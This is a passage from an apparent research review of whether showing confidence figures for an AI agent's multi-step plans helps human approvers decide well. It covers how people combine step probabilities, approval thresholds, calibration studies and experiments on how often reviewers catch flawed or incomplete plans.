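If people average, the plan with the weak step misleads them less than a plan whose steps all have equally good marks, because the low mark catches their attention and lowers their estimate. They would give a plan of ten steps at 90% each a 90% chance of success, although its chance is only 35%. They would then prefer it to the plan with the weak step, which is more likely to work. The students in Basel ranked pairs fairly well, but every pair contained two events, so the experiments didn't test whether people allow for a plan's length.

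If people anchor on the first step, their estimates should be lower when the weak step comes first and higher when it comes last, after four reassuring marks.

The evidence from Basel counts against random error as the main cause. If noise produced conjunction errors, the least consistent people should have made the most errors. In the first experiment, consistency and errors were unrelated, and in the second, the students who made the most errors were the most consistent. The size of the bias is also hard to explain by noise. Students who had to remember their estimates put a 25% box at 34% on average and an 85% box at 78%, which implies a *d* between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, the formula adds at most 20 points, and only to events that never happen. Yet these students overestimated pairs by 20 points on average. Costello and Watts allow that judgements of combinations could be noisier than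 judgements of single events, which would narrow the gap.

They also have a good objection to averaging. If everyone averaged, people would make conjunction errors for almost every pair of events with unequal chances, and they don't. Their main evidence comes from asking people for the chances of *A*, *B*, both, and either. In probability theory, the first two add up to the same total as the last two. The model predicts that people's answers will do the same on average, because the random errors cancel out, and they came close. However, weighted averaging also makes the totals match if people favour the lower figure for "both" exactly as much as they favour the higher one for "either".

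No single rule fits everyone. Averaging predicted estimates better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students who had to remember their figures, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see them. Approvers who are shown an agent's confidence in each step would probably differ in the same way, so one could put the confidence of the whole plan at 59% and another at 90% after reading the same screen.

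None of these experiments used an AI agent's plan. Researchers could test this directly by showing people plans of two, five and ten steps, with each step marked 90%, and asking how likely each plan is to succeed. If estimates barely fell as the plans got longer, that would suggest people were averaging. Moving one low-confidence step from the start of a plan to the end would test for anchoring.

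### Step confidence, plan confidence or both

If a display shows confidence only for each step, the approver has to estimate the whole plan's chance of success herself. She can't do this reliably, even if she knows how to combine probabilities, because the display doesn't show how the steps depend on one another. It can still help her decide which steps to check, provided that the steps marked less certain are more likely to be wrong.

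A single confidence figure for the whole plan saves the approver from having to combine the figures for each step. If the developer estimates it from the results of whole runs, it can also reflect linked failures, retries and missing steps. But it doesn't show the approver what to check. A figure of 59% could describe five steps at 90%, or four near-certain steps and one doubtful purchase that the approver could resolve by asking one question.

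Showing both the plan's confidence and each step's confidence would let approvers check one against the other. If every step is at 90%, a plan confidence of 95% makes sense only if the agent can recover from failures, and a plan confidence of 40% makes sense only if something outside the listed steps can go wrong. But an approver who averages the steps might see a correct plan confidence of 59% above five steps at 90%, decide that the 59% is a mistake, and trust the step figures instead.

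A running total could show how the confidence of the steps combines. The screen would show 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% beside the five Lisbon steps, and each figure would be the chance that this step and all the earlier ones succeed. The totals would be accurate only if each step's own mark gave its chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded. Nilsson and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce conjunction errors worked better when they made the calculation easier than when they taught people the rule, which is a reason to let the software do the multiplying.

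### A system that multiplies

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates an overall confidence from smaller parts. It starts with the claim that the agent has completed its task, which a language model splits into smaller claims that must all be true for the task to have succeeded. If the task was to fix a function that skipped the last number in a list, two such claims would be that the function now handles every number and that the change introduced no new faults.

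The model then searches the record of the run for evidence and notes whether each item supports a claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. A successful trial of the function would support the first claim. A claim would be left unverified if the agent gave up on running the project's tests. A language model then estimates the probability of each claim separately, and the system multiplies the estimates.

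King and colleagues tested this on runs by three agents, built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, across three benchmarks. The table compares it with asking the same scoring model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely it was that the run succeeded. The ECE uses bins with roughly equal numbers of runs.

| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | ECE, asked directly | ECE, multiplied claims | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, multiplied claims |
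|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 73% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 39% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 49% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Calibration improved on all three benchmarks, but discrimination did not improve overall and got worse on the coding tasks. In further coding runs by Claude Code, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but discrimination (AUROC) fell from 0.64 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

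The better calibration depended on scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores, not just on splitting up the task. In a separate comparison, the scoring model saw all the claims and evidence but gave one overall figure, and the ECE was 0.35. Scoring the claims one by one and multiplying the results reduced it to 0.10. Part of this improvement may be arithmetic. An overconfident model scores each claim too high, but multiplying several figures below 100% lowers the total, so six claims at 90% come to 53%. That would correct an inflated average without showing which runs had failed, which resembles the pattern in the table. King and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage after they applied a standard correction for overconfidence, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

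Multiplying the confidence in each claim relies on the claims being independent once the record of the run is known. King and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold, but multiplying still gave better calibration than other rules that need no training, such as taking the mean, the maximum or the theoretical limits.

The system produces both an overall confidence and a confidence for each claim, so a reader who sees a low overall figure can find the doubtful claim and read the evidence. The claims also describe what must be true for the plan to succeed, which a list of steps may not. For the Lisbon trip, they might include that the flight lands before the employee's talk and that her employer will reimburse the hotel.

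However, the system scores finished runs. At the approval gate, it would have the same problem as the critic built by Zeng and colleagues, because the agent hasn't found a flight yet. The results in the table don't show how well the system would work before a run.

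## Whether a confidence display improves the decision to approve

A confidence display can make an approver's belief about a plan more accurate without changing whether she approves it. The display improves her decision only if it moves her estimate of the plan's chance of success to the correct side of her approval threshold, which depends on what she stands to gain and lose.

### The approval threshold

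Suppose the Lisbon plan would save the employee €50 worth of time if it works and cost her €150 in fees if it fails, while rejecting it costs her nothing. If *p* is the plan's chance of success, *G* the gain and *L* the loss, approving is worth on average

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With *G* = 50 and *L* = 150, the threshold is 150/200, or 75%. An approver who takes the five 90% marks to mean a 90% chance for the whole trip expects to gain €30, so she approves. One who puts the chance at 59% expects to lose €32, so she rejects. If 59% is correct, each approval based on the optimistic reading loses €32 on average.

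The same misreading does no harm if the bookings are refundable. If a failed trip costs only €10, the threshold falls to 17% and both readers approve. If a failed trip costs nine times what a successful one gains, the threshold is 90%, and even the more optimistic reader has no clear reason to approve.

*G* and *L* have to be measured relative to what happens after a rejection. If the employee would then book the trip herself and gain €20, approving the agent's plan has to be worth more than €20 instead of more than zero, which raises the threshold from 75% to 85%. If rejecting the plan would cost her €30 because she loses a cheap fare, the threshold falls to 60%.

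Few approvers will put numbers on these outcomes, but people do respond to the kind of harm an action could cause. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to ask first when the task was sending an email to a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale), because nobody can take back a sent email.

### What the display can be worth

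With a threshold, we can also measure how much calibration and discrimination affect approval decisions. The three agents in the earlier example each proposed 100 plans, 60 of which succeeded. The table shows the results at a threshold of 75% if the approver treats each displayed figure as the plan's actual probability of success.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Plans she approves | Result for 100 plans |
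|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all | None | €0 |
| B | 90% on half, 30% on half | 50, of which 45 succeed | €1,500 gain |
| C | 99% on half, 90% on half | 100, of which 60 succeed | €3,000 loss |

An approver who follows agent A's confidence figure would reject every plan, which she could have decided from the agent's success rate alone. An approver who knew how often agent C's plans succeed at each confidence figure would gain as much as with agent B, but one who takes C's figures at face value would do better with no agent at all.

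Learning to discount agent C's figures could take a long time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people repeatedly decide whether to accept an AI's output or act on their own in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. There was no confidence display, and people relied on the AI mainly according to how accurate they believed it was. After seeing results, they revised that belief about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. They also carried their beliefs over from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. An approver may therefore trust an agent's travel plans partly because it corrects her grammar well.

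A weak signal may not improve the decision even for someone who reads it perfectly. The agent described earlier has plans that succeed half the time overall, with 60% success when it writes "I am sure" and 40% when it writes "I am not sure". Both rates are below the 75% threshold for approval, so a sensible approver rejects every plan whatever the agent writes. If the gain and the loss were both €50, the threshold would be 50%, and approving only the "sure" plans would earn €500 for every 100 plans proposed.

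### When checking first pays

An approver can also check the plan before deciding, for example by looking up the conference dates. If a check costs *C* and always shows whether the plan will work, she approves only the plans that pass, so checking is worth *pG* − *C*. That is better than approving immediately if *C* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the average loss from failure, and better than rejecting if *C* is less than *pG*. She should therefore check when

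$$\frac{C}{G} < p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If a check takes €10 worth of time, this range runs from 20% to 93%. Both readers of the Lisbon plan should then check, because 59% and 90% both fall within it. A more expensive check is worthwhile over a narrower range. Once the cost exceeds *GL*/(*G* + *L*), which is €37.50 here, checking is never worthwhile.

Real checks miss some faults. If a €10 check finds only 60% of the plans that would fail, and never raises a false alarm, it is worth paying for only when the plan's chance of success is between 64% and 89%. Without checking, the reader who believes the chance is 59% should now reject the plan and the one who believes it is 90% should approve it, so misreading the display matters again. A check is worth more if the approver can fix what she finds, since correcting a wrong date, for example, turns a failure into a success.

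Step confidence could make checking cheaper, but only if the low marks tend to fall on the steps that fail.

### When the approver knows something the agent does not

So far the approver has used the agent's figure as her own, but this can be a mistake when she knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent displays 90% confidence in a travel plan, and the figure is well calibrated because nine out of ten such plans succeed across all employees. If her passport expired last month and the agent can't see that, her trip will almost certainly fail.

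Most private knowledge is less decisive, and the employee can use Bayes' theorem to combine it with the agent's figure. A plan confidence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Suppose she hears that hotels near the venue are filling up, and suppose such news is five times as likely before a failed trip as before a successful one. Dividing the odds by five gives 1.8 to 1, or 64%, which is below her threshold. She should do this only if the agent hasn't already taken the shortage into account, or she will count it twice.

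People can't do such calculations for every plan. A simpler habit is to be more willing to approve when the agent is more confident and when they are more confident themselves. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this sensible habit can prevent good decisions even when the AI is perfectly calibrated. The problem arises when a person has her own view as well as the AI's figure. If she relies on the figure alone, calibration is enough, and the best rule is to act above a fixed threshold.

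The table gives an invented example with 200 plans, sorted by the agent's confidence and by how the approver felt about each plan before she saw that confidence.

| Agent's confidence | Approver unsure | Approver sure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 of 50 succeed | 45 of 50 succeed |
| 80% | 45 of 50 succeed | 35 of 50 succeed |

The agent is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 plans marked 60% succeed and 80 of the 100 marked 80% do. The approver's own confidence is also informative, because 80% of the plans she is sure about succeed, compared with 60% of the others. With a threshold of 75%, she should approve only the plans marked 60% that she is sure about and the plans marked 80% that she is unsure about. In each group 45 of 50 succeed, and approving both gains €3,000. But she would then be rejecting plans she is sure about when they are marked 80% and approving them when they are marked 60%.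 If she never rejects a plan that she would have approved with a lower mark, the best she can do is approve everything except the plans marked 60% that she is unsure about, which earns €2,500.

This pattern could arise if the agent's doubts are often about things she knows, such as whether she has a visa, while both are confident about familiar destinations and miss the same change in the rules. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that infinitely many such cases exist, but their result doesn't show how common they are in practice.

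Their remedy is a property they call human alignment. It holds if the true chance of success never falls when the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise or stay the same. When it holds, at least one of the best possible decision rules follows the sensible habit. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the AI's figures separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the agent would show 30% or 90% for the plans it now marks 60%, and 90% or 70% for those it now marks 80%, depending on how confident the approver was. She would have to state her confidence before seeing the agent's figure, and the software would need records of many earlier plans at each level of confidence.

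*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three groups, but the game skewed the cards that two of them saw. In the group with the worst alignment, the visible cards leaned towards the AI's figure, which hid the information the AI lacked. When people in this group started with the wrong guess, they ended with the best one at least 15 percentage points less often than people in the other two groups.

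The cards themselves may partly explain that difference, because the groups saw different evidence. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison. Its cards were skewed in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers adjusted the AI's figures using data from 302 other people. The adjustment raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points, and there was only weak evidence that it helped people whose first guess was wrong. For a travel agent with far fewer comparable cases, it may be simpler to ask users for their private knowledge, since one question about the passport would be enough.

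### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

An approver may believe a figure and still not give it its full weight when she decides. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, people give too little weight to high probabilities and too much to low ones. The usual formula for the weight of a probability *p* is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

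*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) weights stated probabilities using γ = 0.71, a value other researchers had estimated for Americans. A stated 90% then has a weight of about 79%, and a stated 10% about 17%. An approver who required a weight of at least 75% would reject plans until the displayed confidence reached about 87%.

The researchers tried to cancel this effect by displaying a different number, chosen so that its weight would equal the true probability. They compared five versions of a prediction system:

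- the raw scores of a neural network;
- the same scores after calibration;
- calibrated scores with the correction for weighting;
- raw scores with the correction;
- corrected scores paired with random outcomes.

In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

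Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. The correlation was highest when the scores were both corrected and calibrated, although for loans the difference from the corrected raw scores was not statistically significant. People reported about the same trust in every version except the random one, which they trusted less.

The weak effect of calibration is unsurprising, because the raw scores were already fairly well calibrated. Their calibration error was 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans, and calibration reduced both to below 0.01. The coding agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues had calibration errors several times larger, so calibrating an agent's confidence could matter more.

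A higher correlation also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Someone can follow a prediction closely when she should override it, and a cautious loan officer can follow the scores but set her approval threshold too high. The loan officers earned bonuses for good decisions, so comparing bonuses could have helped show whether the correction improved those decisions, but Nizri and colleagues report only the overall average, $0.31.

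A more basic objection is that a corrected score no longer reports the true probability. Under this formula, the display has to show about 97% for readers to give a 90% chance its full weight. The approximation that Nizri and colleagues use gives 99.8%, so a screen that rounds to whole numbers would show 100% for a plan that fails one time in ten.

Overstating an agent's confidence can be defended if it helps people make better decisions than the accurate number would. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated confidence did improve people's final answers. But the correction assumes that everyone weighs probabilities like the average American in a survey. It would mislead an approver who takes the numbers literally or calculates with them. If an agent displayed 97% for each of five independent steps that had a 90% chance of success, multiplying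 the displayed figures would give 86% for a plan whose real chance is 59%. The correction would also make any later comparison between the agent's figures and its record unreliable. And in prospect theory, weights describe how people choose, not what they believe, so a person who underweights 90% may already believe it, and showing her 97% would give her a false belief in order to change her choice.

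### Better trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reported an early result that discouraged many researchers. According to the summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), showing confidence for each case made people more willing to accept the recommendations the AI was confident in than those it was unsure of. Designers would hope for this effect, but people's decisions didn't improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when they rejected a recommendation it was unsure of, they had no better answer.

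The result is a warning mainly about tasks that someone has to complete. If the employee would make the same mistakes booking the trip herself, rightly distrusting the agent's plan doesn't help her, but it can still help if she can decide not to take the trip.

Other experiments have found that displaying confidence improves decisions. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles with an AI's recommendations. Each person saw both well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores. The calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20% (95% interval 18–23%), while the miscalibrated ones improved it by only 2% (0–4%). People tended to accept wrong recommendations that came with high confidence and to reject correct ones that came with low confidence.

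This result looks like the opposite of what Nizri and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things and probably differed in how bad the uncalibrated scores were. Confidence scores that are high for wrong answers and low for correct ones also fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones, so some of the benefit that Fregosi and colleagues attribute to calibration may come from better ranking. This matters a lot for an agent's plans, where ranking is the harder problem.

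### Does hedging lower acceptance of the right moves too?

A confidence display might raise average accuracy by making people reject more of the AI's mistakes, or by making them reject more of its output, whether right or wrong. The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues separates these two effects. It also resembles an approval decision more closely than the puzzle and loan studies do, because people judged an agent's actions.

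The agent, built on GPT-4.1, placed pieces in a puzzle by following instructions from a person who could see the target pattern but not the available pieces. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" might fit two of them. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the instructor's side and judged each of the agent's moves. They could accept it, undo it, ask the agent to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions:

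- the agent's original message;
- the message with a precise description of the piece it had chosen;
- the description, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the correct ones;
- the description, with doubt added wherever the agent's own uncertainty was high;
- the original message with a view of the board.

| Version | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
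|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, doubt on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, doubt from the agent's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and visible board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Describing the piece helped considerably, even without mentioning uncertainty, because people could compare what the agent had done with what they had asked for. An approver may similarly gain more from "Lisbon, 14–16 May" in a plan than from a percentage beside "Buy the flight".

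Adding doubt to the wrong moves lowered acceptance of those moves by a further 21 points and of correct moves by only five. Participants then judged the agent's moves about as well as people who could see the board did. But to place the doubt, the researchers had to know which moves were wrong, and no real agent can know that.

When doubt was placed according to the agent's own uncertainty, the pattern reversed, with acceptance falling by about seven points for wrong moves and 19 for correct ones compared with the description alone. Neither fall was statistically significant, but this version was clearly worse than the one with perfectly placed doubt. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% on correct moves that the agent hedged. It rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, on wrong moves that the agent did not hedge, perhaps because people took the absence of doubt as reassurance.

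The agent's uncertainty was too poor a guide. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 across all the recorded moves, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the harder ones used with participants. It hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, since 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. Newer models may not solve this. When Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 along with GPT-4.1, the models' uncertainty predicted their mistakes with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.66.

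Whether badly placed doubt does harm also depends on the stakes. Suppose accepting a correct move gains €50 and any other response gains or loses nothing. If accepting a wrong move costs €50, people shown only the description would lose about €410 over 100 moves, and those shown the agent's own hedges would lose about €520. If accepting a wrong move costs €150, the losses are about €4,070 and €3,740, so people lose less with the hedges. The hedges made people more cautious in general, which helps when most moves are wrong and mistakes are expensive. At those stakes, however, rejecting every move would have been better than using any of the five versions. The participants had nothing to gain or lose, so they had little reason to adjust their caution to the stakes.

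### Experiments on whole plans

None of these studies asked people to approve a plan before it ran. The closest tests come from robotics. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 255 people supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination without being caught by pursuers. The supervisors looked at a map and either authorised or cancelled the delivery. Some also read the vehicle's assessment, in words, of its likely performance, the quality of its planning method, or both. The researchers paid participants for successful deliveries and deducted a lot for captures and a little for cancellations.

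Supervisors who saw both assessments completed significantly more deliveries than the others and trusted the vehicle slightly more. The display improved a real approval decision, made in advance and with something at stake. In their summary, Israelsen and colleagues don't give the size of the improvement, or how often supervisors authorised runs that failed and cancelled runs that would have succeeded.

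A related experiment shows why those two rates matter. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. Before some runs, the robot reported its confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". People could let it drive, steer it themselves or abandon the run. They began each run with five points and lost all five for a crash, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move they steered. Quitting left two points and success left five, so someone who didn't want to steer should have given up only when the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

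Informative reports led to significantly fewer crashes than no reports, but people also abandoned more runs. Abandoning some of those extra runs may have been a good decision, but others may have been likely to succeed. Conlon and colleagues also tested reports chosen at random but left them out of this comparison, so the comparison can't separate the value of the information from the caution that any report might cause. The statistical test also treated 904 runs as independent although each person had completed several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

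Both robots had an advantage over a language-model agent because each had a mathematical model of its small environment and could simulate its plan many times before setting off. Conlon's robot ran 100 simulations for each map. An agent that books travel has no such model of airlines, hotels and the employee's wishes, so its confidence before a run is less reliable. The robotics experiments show that people can use a good forecast of a plan's success, but they give little reason to expect the same benefit from a poor one.

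A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that displays calibrated confidence in a language-model agent's multi-step plan and measures what people approve. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) and *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) had people judge such plans, but without a confidence display. Such an experiment may exist in work the search missed or in unpublished tests by companies that sell agents.

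Judging from the closest studies, if an agent's confidence separates good plans from bad ones, approvers will probably reject more of the bad ones and still approve most of the good ones, as participants did when Poelitz and colleagues showed doubt in exactly the right places. If it separates them as poorly as today's agents usually do before a run, approvers may become more or less cautious without getting better at telling good plans from bad. The effect of showing confidence for each step is harder to predict, because the puzzle participants judged one move at a time and never had to combine several figures.

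An experiment that found no benefit would be hard to interpret, because people might have misread the confidence figures or the figures might have been uninformative. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by calculating what an ideal approver would have earned from the same display. At the stakes used here, that would be nothing for agent A, so redesigning the display would not help. For agent B it would be €1,500, so if people shown its figures earned only €300, a better display or better instructions could help them earn more.

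## What approvers catch and miss when a plan looks plausible

An approver reads the plan as well as the confidence figure beside each step. If the plan is clear and tidy, she may believe in it before she considers the figure, and a low figure would then have to change her mind. Researchers have studied how people judge plans, explanations and single actions without a confidence display, and their results show what else would influence an approver who had one.

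### Trust in good plans and flawed ones

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a request to a bank or booking service.

The researchers let some people control the planning, some the execution, some both and some neither. People who controlled the planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started. People who controlled the execution saw each action in advance and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with another. People without control had to accept what the agent produced. Everyone could earn a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

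Participants also answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Three of the agent's six original plans earned a 5, and the other three had flaws. The researchers called a participant's trust calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

By this measure, trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups, but this varied widely between tasks. When the original plan was good, 75–97% of people had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group, compared with only 3–27% when it was flawed. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the good plans and the same share trusted the flawed ones.

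The table shows the results for the 63 people who had no control over either stage.

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Agent did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

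The researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the plan's rating. As a result, people who trusted the credit card plan counted as wrong, although the agent usually paid the bill correctly, and people who trusted the Japan plan counted as right, although the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Trust was also a poor guide to outcomes, since between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan while the success rates ranged from 0% to 98%.

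The three flawed plans were also for the three riskiest tasks. People tended to trust a plan less when they thought the task was risky, so if anything the risk should have made them warier of the flawed plans.

The worst flaw was hard to see. The currency plan put two trades in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the agent skipped the second trade. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the step looked fine in ordinary English. People might more easily catch flaws that don't depend on how the software works.

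### What editing repaired and what it broke

Some people who had control over the planning improved the currency plan by splitting the step, which raised the plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.35. Of the people with this control, 10–13% got both trades done, compared with none of those without it. Most people still missed the problem.

Letting people control the execution raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from about 5% to 22%, because they could reject the wrong itinerary when the agent chose it. Reviewing the plan more carefully before approving it would not have caught that mistake, since the plan itself was correct.

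Editing also damaged good plans. The average ratings of the three plans that started at 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the success rate for setting alarms fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People used the delete-step button 394 times, more than the add (183) and split (126) buttons combined. The researchers don't report which edits did the damage, but deleting a step that looks redundant can easily leave a gap in the plan. Across all six tasks, control over the planning did not significantly change the success rate.

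Letting people edit the plans also did not help them judge which ones to trust. It significantly worsened the calibration of their trust on the alarm task and had little effect on it for the other tasks. People who could edit the plans were less confident in them and found the work more demanding and frustrating. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and added that a couple had clearly needed revisiting.

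GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so we can't infer much about current agents from these success rates. The results on trust may be more applicable, because newer models write plans that look at least as plausible.

### Plans that people leave alone

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested plan review with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built a plan mode for an agent in Microsoft Excel. The agent asked about anything unclear in the request, then proposed up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat or run only the first few steps. In a February 2026 study, 24 spreadsheet users each did one task with this mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. Half made a budget and a schedule, and the others used data to choose a holiday and a film.

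Only ten of the 24 people changed the first plan at all, and two edited its steps directly. On average, people stated 4.1 requirements when answering the agent's questions but only 0.7 after seeing the plan.

Someone who approves a plan unedited may have skimmed it, or may have read it and found that it already contained what she wanted because she had just answered several questions about her budget. The researchers counted edits and recorded what people said as they worked, but they didn't report how much of each plan people read, so the results don't distinguish these cases. The researchers also couldn't measure what people missed, because the tasks had no single right answer and the plans contained no planted mistakes. A researcher watched each session, which probably made people more careful than they would be alone.

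The finished workbooks were similar with and without a plan. People were satisfied with 22 of the 24 workbooks made with a plan and 23 of the 24 made without one. Working with a plan took longer overall (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8), but people spent fewer turns correcting the result (1.4 compared with 2.2).

Most people still preferred the plan mode, and 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, though almost nobody did. Kumar and colleagues see this sense of control as a benefit in itself. But it is weak evidence of oversight, because a person can feel in control of a plan she has barely examined.

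Experienced developers may also rely too heavily on a plan once they have read it. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The Japan task shows how that can go wrong.

### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of flaw people notice in an AI's reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with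 the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The detection rates flatter the participants a little, because some of them also reported errors in sound explanations. AUROC, the measure used earlier for an agent's confidence, takes such false alarms into account. For a yes-or-no answer, it is

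$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{2}$$

This gives 0.77 for contradictions, 0.75 for invented details and 0.62 for missing steps. So people were about as good at telling an explanation with missing steps from a sound one as coding agents are at predicting their own success before they start.

A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but to notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there. Some of the removed steps may also have seemed too obvious to state, in which case readers were reasonable not to report an error.

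People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82), and agreement and trust were each associated with reporting fewer errors. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mostly reflects agreement with the verdict, but they caution that their results don't show that agreement makes people less attentive. Finding a flaw could also give people a reason to disagree. Unnoticed flaws barely lowered trust. People who missed the error in a flawed explanation gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who reported an error gave 1.99.

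If agreement does make people less careful, plans are especially hard to review carefully. A plan's goal is usually the approver's own, so she will nearly always like the intended outcome.

A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt". Tone barely changed agreement or trust. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where people could compare many answers, confident wording did raise belief. The percentages for the three tones appear to include sound explanations, because their average is well below the average detection rate for flawed ones. Part of the decline may therefore be fewer false alarms, although the researchers report that the effect was strongest for missing steps.

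Making moral judgements about pictures is very different from reviewing travel plans, and the first question told participants that there might be an error. An approver gets no such hint, so she might miss more. But she may also know the task much better than the participants did, which would help her notice a gap.

Having another AI system look for gaps is an imperfect solution. In a 2026 revision of the paper, six models given the same task caught 30–68% of missing steps and 70–94% of contradictions. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% in one comparison, but it also led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

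### A missing step has no confidence mark

Step confidence can't warn an approver about a missing step, such as getting a visa, because there is nothing to put the mark beside.

Let *q* be the chance that the plan lacks something essential. If such a gap always ruins the trip, and gaps are no more common in plans with weak steps, then

$$P(\text{plan succeeds}) = (1-q)\times P(\text{all listed steps succeed})$$

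If the Lisbon plan's steps are independent and there is a 20% chance that the plan has a gap, its chance of success falls from 59% to 47%, but the marks on the screen stay the same.

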